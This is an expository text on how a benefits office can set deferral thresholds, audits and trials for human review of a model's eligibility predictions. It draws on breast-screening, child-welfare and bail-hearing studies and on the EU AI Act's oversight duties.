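Deferral is a rule by which the model leaves a case to a human instead of deciding it. Suppose a wrongful payment costs the benefits office £3,000 and a wrongful refusal, being four times as bad, counts as £12,000. If p is the probability that an applicant is ineligible, the model pays her when p is 0.8 or lower and refuses her otherwise. The expected cost of letting it decide is

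3,000p if p ≤ 0.8, and 12,000(1 − p) if p > 0.8.

The expected cost of error is highest at a probability of 0.8, where it is £2,400, and falls on either side. If a review takes half an hour, costs £15 and halves the expected cost, it is worth doing whenever that cost is above £30. This is true for every application with a probability between 0.01 and 0.9975, so a rule based only on error costs would send almost every application to a human.

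In practice, staff capacity sets the cut-off. If caseworkers have time for 1,000 reviews a year, the office should rank all 20,000 applicants by expected cost and defer the top 1,000. If the thousandth has an expected cost of £1,800, the office defers people whose probability of being ineligible is between 0.6 and 0.85. A simpler rule, deferring anyone for whom the model's more likely answer has a probability below 70%, would cover people between 0.3 and 0.7. Caseworkers would then review an applicant at 0.35, whose expected cost is £1,050, but not one at 0.82, whose expected cost is £2,160 because the model refuses her despite an 18% chance that she is eligible.

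Managers can also use the cut-off to see what more staff would be worth, since the next review in the queue would cost £15 and save about £900.

The weakest assumption is that a review always removes half of the cost, because caseworkers may correct most mistakes in one kind of case and none in another. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) mentions learning to defer, a method that takes both the model's accuracy and the human's into account. To use it, the office would need its caseworkers' decisions on old files with known answers. The office should also track which applicants are sent to review, because they wait longer and many of them may be shift workers.

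### Adding a second reader

Another rule gives every case one human reader and doubtful cases two. If an institution sends a share s of its cases to a second reader, it needs an average of 1 + s readings per case. A benefits office with time for 2,500 readings of its 2,000 refusals can therefore have 500 read twice. A second reading is worthwhile if the expected saving from correcting mistakes that the first reader missed exceeds the cost of the reading and of any new mistakes it introduces.

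Suppose the 500 most doubtful refusals contain 200 mistakes, and each caseworker misses 30% of them. One caseworker reading every case would miss 60. Two who each read every case would both miss only 18 if their errors were independent, but colleagues with the same training and the same file will probably overlook many of the same mistakes. The second reader should at least not know what the first decided.

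### Asking for more information

If the doubt comes from a missing document, neither reader can resolve it. The freelance designer's two invoices would settle her case, so the office should ask for them. The danger is that some people never reply. Suppose 10% of eligible applicants don't answer such requests, the office refuses everyone who doesn't answer, and the document settles every other case. For an applicant whom the office would otherwise pay, asking reduces the expected cost when

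3,000p > 12,000 × 0.1 × (1 − p),

which means when p is above about 0.29. The designer, at 0.65, is well above that. But if the office asked 1,000 applicants at 0.05, it would avoid 50 wrongful payments, worth £150,000, and wrongly refuse 95 people, at a cost of £1.14 million. If phone calls cut the share who don't reply from 10% to 2%, the cut-off would drop to about 0.07. An office that can't read all the replies in time should raise the cut-off. Above 0.8 a request can hardly hurt the applicant, since the office was going to refuse her anyway.

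### Having the human decide first

Under a decide-first rule, the caseworker records her decision before the model's output appears. This prevents the output from influencing how she reads the file, but it saves no time, so the office can apply the rule only to as many cases as its staff can decide without the model's help.

It also needs a cut-off for when a disagreement should prompt a second look. By the model's estimate, the expected costs of refusing and paying differ by

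£15,000 × |p − 0.8|.

If the caseworker refuses someone at 0.7 or pays someone at 0.9, her decision looks £1,500 worse than the alternative. An office with little time to review decisions should start with those where this difference is largest. The prompt should ask her to reconsider but leave her decision in place unless she changes it, because she may know something that isn't in the model's data.

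People who have already chosen an answer can be slow to change it. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved puzzles alone and got 37.0% right. After seeing the AI's answers they got 49.8%, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. The more confident they had been, the less often they switched. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether deciding first helped or hurt.

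Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players in teams that agreed on an answer before seeing the answers from two AIs. Teams seldom abandoned a right answer for an AI's wrong one. But when one of the AIs repeated a team's mistake, the team missed the chance to correct it 64.5% of the time. When a team and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence score to choose between their answers worked about as well as chance.

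### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

The best field evidence on sorting cases comes from breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every scan and radiologists are scarce. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that arrangement or to AI-supported reading, in which software scored each scan from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans had a single reader. That averages about 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, which is consistent with the 44% drop in workload that the trial measured.

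The AI-supported group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, according to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The final results, published in January 2026, cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial aimed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and it succeeded, with a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). It did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer, which matches the counts (82 and 93), but chance could easily produce that difference.

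Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same, and this effect alone would have raised it to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

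The software also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so the trial can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the marks. Sorting clearly reduced the workload, but taking a reader away from 90% of scans seems unlikely to have helped find more cancers. The marks probably explain much of that increase, perhaps along with closer attention to the scans that scored 10.

The German PRAIM study was larger but observational. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software tagged the least suspicious scans "normal" and gave no assessment of uncertain ones. For the most suspicious scans it used a "safety net", a form of the decide-first rule in which the radiologist read the scan unaided and saw an alert only if she had judged it clear.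 The developers set the two cut-offs on older German scans so that about 60% would get the tag and 1.5% would trigger the safety net.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them. Those changes led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recalls were about the same.

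That comparison is much less reliable than the Swedish one. Radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI software, and some used it for the scans with a "normal" tag, then switched to other software for the rest. The researchers discovered this during the study and had to change their analysis. Without adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the estimated gain depends on the correction being right. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000, about 0.6 was a non-invasive type that may never become dangerous. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

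Thresholds may need to be reset when a system is used in a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers had to recalibrate the threshold for Google's mammography system when they ran it on live scans at 12 British sites, because the scans differed too much from the earlier data.

### When officials can overrule a score

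Sending a case to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer can tell when the model is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues had a rare chance to check this because of a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-maltreatment hotline see a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home is 18 or more, the screen labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. After the system launched in 2016, the fault caused some scores to be calculated from wrong inputs. The researchers later worked out what those scores should have been.

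Staff investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label, but 57% of those that had it only because of an error. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases they visited, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had picked out families who needed help.

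Most of the errors were small. A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the model should have produced, and that output could also be wrong about the child. Staff could also open the original records, which still had the correct facts, and they had learned the job before the score existed. A caseworker who had only the score and a summary built from the same faulty inputs would have had little to rely on except the call.

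In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, covering 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. For a random set of households, the teams could look up a score based mainly on the family's history with child protection. They didn't have to use the score, and it didn't take into account the new allegation, which they had just heard.

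With the score available, children did better by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046) on an index of hospital visits that can indicate abuse or neglect. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, though this result is less certain (p = 0.068). The researchers had chosen the index's components in advance but not how to combine them, so this evidence is encouraging rather than conclusive.

The teams did not investigate more families than before, either overall or among those with high scores. They chose different families to investigate at every level of risk, and the children whose families they did not investigate had fewer such hospital visits afterwards. Their notes contained more about who had custody and what had changed recently. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those whose notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score let the teams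 search old records less and give more attention to the new report.

They also estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. However, no group in the trial used the score alone, and on children's health the difference between the teams and a favourable estimate for the score alone was not statistically significant.

A score made no such difference in a courtroom in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise or to demand cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from about 1,900 hearings, in a random half of which the judge received a risk assessment and a recommendation. Nobody can observe what people given cash bail would have done on a simple promise, but the comparison still works. Count it as an error to release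 someone who then offends, or to demand bail from someone who wouldn't have. Then

errors = people given bail + 2 × released people who offend − everyone who would offend if released.

The last number is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers compare the groups.

The judge agreed with the recommendation about 6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but was wrong just as often. Following the recommendations automatically would generally have been worse, because they demanded bail from more people who would have behaved. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. The trial covered a single judge, but its main result fits the wider research on courts,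 where *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) finds at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

The child-protection teams had time to talk and knew the allegation. The judge's score was based on age and criminal history, much of which a judge would probably consider anyway. These differences may explain why the results differed, although the studies also differ in nearly everything else.

### Errors that review misses

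A rule based on uncertainty never sends confident mistakes to human review. In the benefits office, reviewing the 500 doubtful refusals leaves 100 mistakes among the other 1,500. In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers in scans that the software had tagged as normal, but only because they still read those scans. Missed cancers may cause symptoms later, but wrongful refusals stay hidden, so the office should review some confident refusals at random. It could expect to find six or seven mistakes in every 100 it reviews.

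Reviewers may also look less carefully. The German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with a "normal" tag and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. Spending less time is sensible if the tag is right, but it makes the reading a weaker check on the tag. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when AI advice was wrong, and notes that vigilance declines with tiredness and heavy caseloads. Reviewers' skills may fade too. In one study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

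Staff turnover makes this worse. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena, 2023) summarises two years of observation at an agency where inexperienced caseworkers relied on scores because they assumed the scores were objective. Caseworkers take about two years to become proficient, and many leave before then. Other caseworkers made the scores less accurate by altering them to get foster parents higher pay, because good homes were scarce.

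A caseworker who has no more information than the model may find its uncertain cases just as hard to judge, as in the income-guessing experiment. The office should send her only the kinds of cases where she can find out more, and request documents or apply a cautious default for the rest.

### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the institution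 using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For benefits systems, these duties now start in December 2027. Neither article specifies what share of a system's errors overseers must catch.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring people to oversee algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight required. The policies then give false assurance, because an agency can adopt a poor algorithm, point to the person who checks it, and blame that person when it fails. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both to public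 review before adoption.

One reply is that people sometimes catch errors, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did. Another is that abolishing the duty might lead to something like Australia's aged-care system instead of Green's public review. In that system, assessors can see that a result is wrong but have no power to change it. Both replies support giving people the power to overrule a model, but they don't show that a particular office's reviewers use it well.

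Green's objection is strongest when a caseworker has three minutes per case and sees only the word "refuse". It is much weaker when she hears from the applicant and can open the original records. An office can test its reviewers by giving them 200 old refusals with known answers, 30 of them wrong, and counting how many of the 30 they overturn and how many of the other 170 they uphold. If they overturn only five of the 30, the office should not tell applicants that a human checks every refusal.

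## Testing whether a mechanism improves decisions

An office can test its reviewers on 200 old refusals with known answers to see how many mistakes they catch in those files. This test doesn't show whether fewer eligible people go without money after the office opens a reporting channel, gives claimants a vote or changes what caseworkers see. To measure that, the office needs to decide, before anyone looks at the results, which errors to count and what to compare the count with.

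### What to count

In United States audits of refused unemployment benefit, the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, reports that in 2023 auditors found errors in 97.45% of California's "monetary" refusals, those based on a worker's past earnings. But only 25.58% of these refusals were improper, meaning that the worker was entitled to the money. Most of the errors came from mishandling a check of recent earnings that wouldn't have changed the result. If California had carried out that check properly, the error rate would have fallen by more than half, but no more workers would have received benefit.

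Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Federal Fiscal Year (FFY) 24 FoodShare Quality Control Data* (2025) gives an error rate of 18.14% for refusals and terminations of food assistance, down from 21.84% a year earlier. Because that rate also counts unclear letters, better letters could explain the fall without any improvement in the decisions.

The benefits office should count wrongful refusals as a share of all applications, at a fixed time such as six months after each person applied. A count on the day of the decision letter would miss the effect of appeals, which can only reverse a wrongful refusal after it has been made. The office also has to count wrongful payments. Suppose a new screen prevents 60 wrongful refusals a year, worth £720,000 if each costs £12,000. If it also causes 240 extra wrongful payments at £3,000 each, they cost another £720,000 and cancel the gain.

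### What to compare it with

Suppose the mechanism is a screen that shows caseworkers the model's probability. The office could compare the results with any of these:

| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The old process, last year | Whether errors fell, for whatever reason |
| The model alone | Whether the caseworkers add anything |
| Caseworkers alone | Whether the model adds anything |
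| The same process without the probability, at the same time | Whether the probability helped |

Only the last comparison isolates the display's effect, and only if the office assigns applications at random. Last year's applicants may have differed from this year's, and a recession or a training course could also change the error rate. Random assignment isn't enough if the procedures for the two groups differ in more than one way, as they did in the Swedish breast-screening trial.

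Channels and transfers of authority are harder to test. The office could print the channel's address on a random half of its refusal letters and compare how many refusals are corrected in each half. But if the reports lead a developer to fix how the model counts wages, applicants in both halves benefit, and the comparison would not detect the most valuable result. To measure that benefit, the office would have to compare several branches or audit refusals before and after the repair.

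A claimants' panel that votes on the threshold affects everyone at once. With the panel's consent, the office could apply the new threshold to a random half of applications for a year. It could also calculate how many errors each threshold would have made on old files with known answers. This is cheaper but doesn't measure the panel's other effects.

### Agreement, trust and complaints

Suppose caseworkers decide 1,000 applications, then see the model's output and may change their minds. Alone, they would get 700 right, and the model would get 800 right. Here is how often they follow the model on two different screens when they disagree with it:

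| | Files | Followed the model, screen A | Followed the model, screen B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model was right | 200 | 100 | 160 |
| Only the caseworker was right | 100 | 20 | 80 |

In another 600 files both were right, and in 100 both were wrong. The caseworkers make 780 correct decisions with either screen, but they agree with the model 82% of the time on screen A and 94% on screen B. A manager who judged the screens by agreement would choose B, even though it produces no more correct decisions than A.

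The usual measure of over-reliance, the share of wrong outputs that people accept, is also misleading here. On screen A, caseworkers accepted 120 of the model's 200 mistakes, or 60%. But in 100 of those 120 files, the caseworker had already made the same mistake.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and describes two measures that exclude such files. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and theirs was wrong (50% on screen A, 80% on B). Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when it is right and the AI's is wrong (80% on A, 20% on B). Screen B makes caseworkers better at taking good advice and worse at rejecting bad advice, even though the totals for the two screens are identical. Both measures require recording the caseworker's own answer before she sees the AI's. Having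 caseworkers decide first takes time, so the office could do this for a random tenth of files.

People's trust and confidence can rise without their decisions improving. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which people decided before seeing the AI's answer, an explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. In another experiment, with questions from a law school admission test, people who saw the AI's probabilities reported more trust than those who saw explanations by experts (4.00 compared with 3.80) but answered fewer questions correctly (47.0% compared with 55.5%). Chance may explain both gaps, but nothing in the results suggests that measuring trust would have identified the better display.

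Satisfaction has the same weakness. The Indonesian villagers, for example, preferred less accurate lists. Complaints may fall because the office makes fewer mistakes or because it has made the complaint form harder to find. They also depend on who has the energy to continue. KFF found that only about 4% of the appeals that Marketplace insurers rejected in 2024 went on to an external review. The overturn rate can also mislead. In the earlier example, it hardly changed while the number of corrected errors fell by two-thirds.

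### Comparing people with the best use of the screen

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people's decisions with the best that anyone could do with the same information. They define reliance as the share of disagreements between the human and the AI in which the human follows the AI. In the 300 disagreements above, this share is 40% on screen A and 80% on screen B.

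Their baseline is the better of two policies, always following the model or always following the caseworker, which here gives 800 correct decisions. Their benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each is right in each kind of case. Suppose both screens show whether a document is missing. In 200 of the disagreements the file is complete, and the model is right in 180 of them. In the other 100 a document is missing, and the caseworker is right in 80. The ideal decision-maker follows the model only when the file is complete and gets 600 + 180 + 80 = 860 right. The caseworkers get 780 right, 80 fewer than the ideal.

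To find out why, Guo and colleagues ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did. On screen A, she would have to follow it on 120 files. She would choose complete files and get 108 right. She would then use the caseworkers' own answers for the remaining 80 complete files (8 right) and the 100 incomplete ones (80 right). Adding the 600 files where everyone was right gives a total of 796 correct decisions.

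| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker | 860 | 860 |
| Ideal, following the model as often as caseworkers did | 796 | 836 |
| Caseworkers | 780 | 780 |
| Lost by following the model too seldom or too often | 64 | 24 |
| Lost by following it on the wrong files | 16 | 56 |

Caseworkers with screen A mostly need a reason to trust the model more, such as its track record. Those with screen B need help telling which files the model gets wrong, and a general warning about over-reliance wouldn't help them much.

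Guo and colleagues applied this to the experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more advice without improving their results. People did rely on the AI too much, but this caused little of the loss in their performance. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even ideal use of their judgement would have added very little. An office can calculate this potential gain before it pays for a new display.

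The benchmark covers only choices between two answers, made with the information on the screen, so a caseworker who phones the applicant could beat it. It is also hard to estimate when every case is unique. Guo and colleagues' main estimates assume the ideal decision-maker could have known each observed answer, which sets the benchmark too high. However, a more cautious version that grouped similar cases supported the same conclusions.

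A better model may not raise the benchmark by much either. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates the value of an AI's signal on its own from its value when combined with what the human knows. If the model's output mainly duplicates what the caseworker can already see, making it more accurate on those cases won't help her. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) shows how to estimate how much useful information the human or the AI leaves unused.

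Caseworkers may also need time to learn how to use a display. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' review. The typical study lasted one session of about 30 cases, and in only 10 studies did participants learn whether they had been right. People who got explanations without that feedback did worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. People who got both tended to do better, but that result could be due to chance, and no study assigned feedback at random. The office could give caseworkers the results of its audits, but in a trial it should give them to both groups. Otherwise, it won't know whether the display or the feedback helped.

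### Finding the missing answers

All these measures require the right answer for each file, which the office doesn't have for people it refuses. Testing only on people it accepted doesn't solve the problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on lending in which tests on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of a model's accuracy and fairness for everyone who applied.

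Statisticians can sometimes estimate missing outcomes from the known ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out the assumptions needed for a single estimate. Among people with the same recorded facts, those with missing outcomes must resemble those with known outcomes, and every kind of person must have some chance of their outcome being observed. If a caseworker refused someone because of something she heard on the phone but didn't record, the first assumption fails, and the method may then yield only a range.

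Auditing a random sample of refusals avoids these assumptions. American states have audited refusals of unemployment benefit this way since 2001. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state draws a weekly sample, totalling 150 cases a year for each of three types of refusal. Investigators then collect the evidence afresh. In 2023, the 7,469 monetary refusals sampled represented about 1.43 million, as O'Rourke reports, and 11.26% were improper, which would be about 161,000. Investigators also trace the causes of errors. In Georgia, wrong wage figures accounted for 98.29% of the errors in monetary refusals.

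The audit is still an imperfect source of truth. Investigators check only the ground on which the state refused the claim, and in 2024 they completed 56% of monetary cases without interviewing the claimant, compared with 19% of audited payments. The benefits office should report the cases it can't resolve. If it samples 200 refusals, finds 24 wrong and can't resolve 40, the error rate in the sample is between 12% and 32%.

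The sample has to be random because the average of hand-picked files can be far from the average of all files. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and a score predicts them perfectly. If an auditor checks every case scored above 0.5 and a tenth of the others, the audited cases average about 0.70. If the benefits office rechecked only its 500 doubtful refusals, it would find 200 mistakes and might conclude that 40% of all its refusals are wrong.

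An agency that rechecks doubtful refusals more often than others can still estimate the total number of mistakes if it knows each file's chance of selection. Suppose it rechecks all 500 doubtful refusals and finds 200 mistakes, then rechecks a random 150 of the other 1,500 and finds ten. Because it checked one in ten of the other refusals, each mistake found there represents ten, so the estimate is 200 + 100 = 300 mistakes.

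Choosing files by the model's confidence makes more sense when the aim is to correct errors. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) compares such methods with random auditing. Random auditing has to cover 95% of decisions to guarantee that uncaught errors average no more than 5% of them, however bad the model is. The office could use confidence to choose most of the files it rechecks and keep a smaller random sample for measurement.

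A lender, which has no repayments to check for the people it refused, would have to grant loans to a random few of them.

### How many applications a trial needs

The benefits office wrongly refuses 1.5% of applicants. Suppose it hopes that the new screen will cut this to 1.2%, which would spare 60 people a year. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference if the screen has no effect. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of applications in each group is

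n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × 0.02663 / 0.000009 ≈ 23,200.

The two groups together need 46,400 applications, which is more than two years' intake. Staff must also recheck about 4,600 refusals to find out which were wrong. Rechecking only half the refusals would barely reduce the work, because the trial would then need nearly twice as many applications.

It is tempting to compare the share of refusals that are wrong instead. Detecting a fall from 15% to 12% takes only about 2,030 refusals in each group, but those come from some 20,300 applications, so the saving is small. The comparison can also give the wrong answer, because the screen affects who gets refused. Suppose it leads caseworkers to pay 60 eligible people and 800 ineligible people whom they would otherwise have refused. Of the remaining 1,140 refusals, 240 are wrong. Wrongful refusals have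 fallen from 1.5% to 1.2% of applications, yet the share of refusals that are wrong has risen from 15% to 21%. Random assignment makes the two groups of applicants alike, but it doesn't make the refused people in each group alike. (The 800 wrongful payments make this a bad screen, but the office would only learn that by counting them separately.)

The 23,200 also assumes that the office assigns each application separately. A caseworker who sees the probability on some files may start to handle the others differently, so the office might prefer to give each caseworker one screen for the whole trial. But caseworkers differ, and a group might do well because it happened to get the careful ones. The number of applications then has to be multiplied by

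1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of applications per caseworker and ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between caseworkers. If their true rates of wrongful refusal typically differ from the average by half a percentage point, ρ is about 0.0019. With 500 applications each, the trial needs about 45,000 applications and 90 caseworkers in each group.

If the office has only 40 caseworkers, it can't reach 80% no matter how long the trial lasts. With more files, the office could measure each person's rate more precisely, but the two groups of 20 would be no better balanced. The office could instead have every caseworker alternate between the screens in randomly chosen weeks, so that each is compared with herself, though some of what she learns from one screen will carry over to the other.

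### What a smaller test can show

With one year's intake, the office would have 10,000 applications in each group. It could reliably detect a fall from 1.5% to about 1.05%, but it would miss a fall to 1.2% more than half the time. The office could therefore learn little about whether the screen helps from a result of "no significant difference".

Testing a display on old files with known answers is cheaper than testing it on live cases. If caseworkers catch 40% of wrongful refusals on the present screen and 60% on the new one, about 95 wrongful refusals on each screen are enough to detect the difference, or somewhat more if each caseworker handles several. The files should again include correct refusals. Caseworkers may be more alert in a test, and they can't phone the applicants, so good results would justify a trial on live cases but couldn't replace one.

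A small audit can show roughly how bad the problem is. A specimen report from the U.S. Department of Labor describes an imaginary state that checked 128 of its 24,304 monetary refusals and estimated that 11.55% were improper, give or take 5.95 percentage points. A claimants' panel could learn from such a result that the problem is real, but not whether it got a little better last year.

### Records to keep from the first day

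The unemployment audit stores about 110 items for each case, some of them both before and after the investigation, so that an analyst can see which facts were wrong. The benefits office can manage with fewer, but it can't reconstruct these later:

- the version of the model, the threshold and the screen in use, and the group to which the office assigned the application
- the data the model received and the score it gave, including for people it accepted
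- the caseworker who handled the file, her decision before she saw the output (where she made one), her final decision and her reason
- the chance that the file had of being picked for an audit, and whether it was picked
- the audit's result, with the original and corrected facts, or a note that staff couldn't settle the case
- every report, request for documents and appeal, with its date and result
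- the date on which the applicant first received any money
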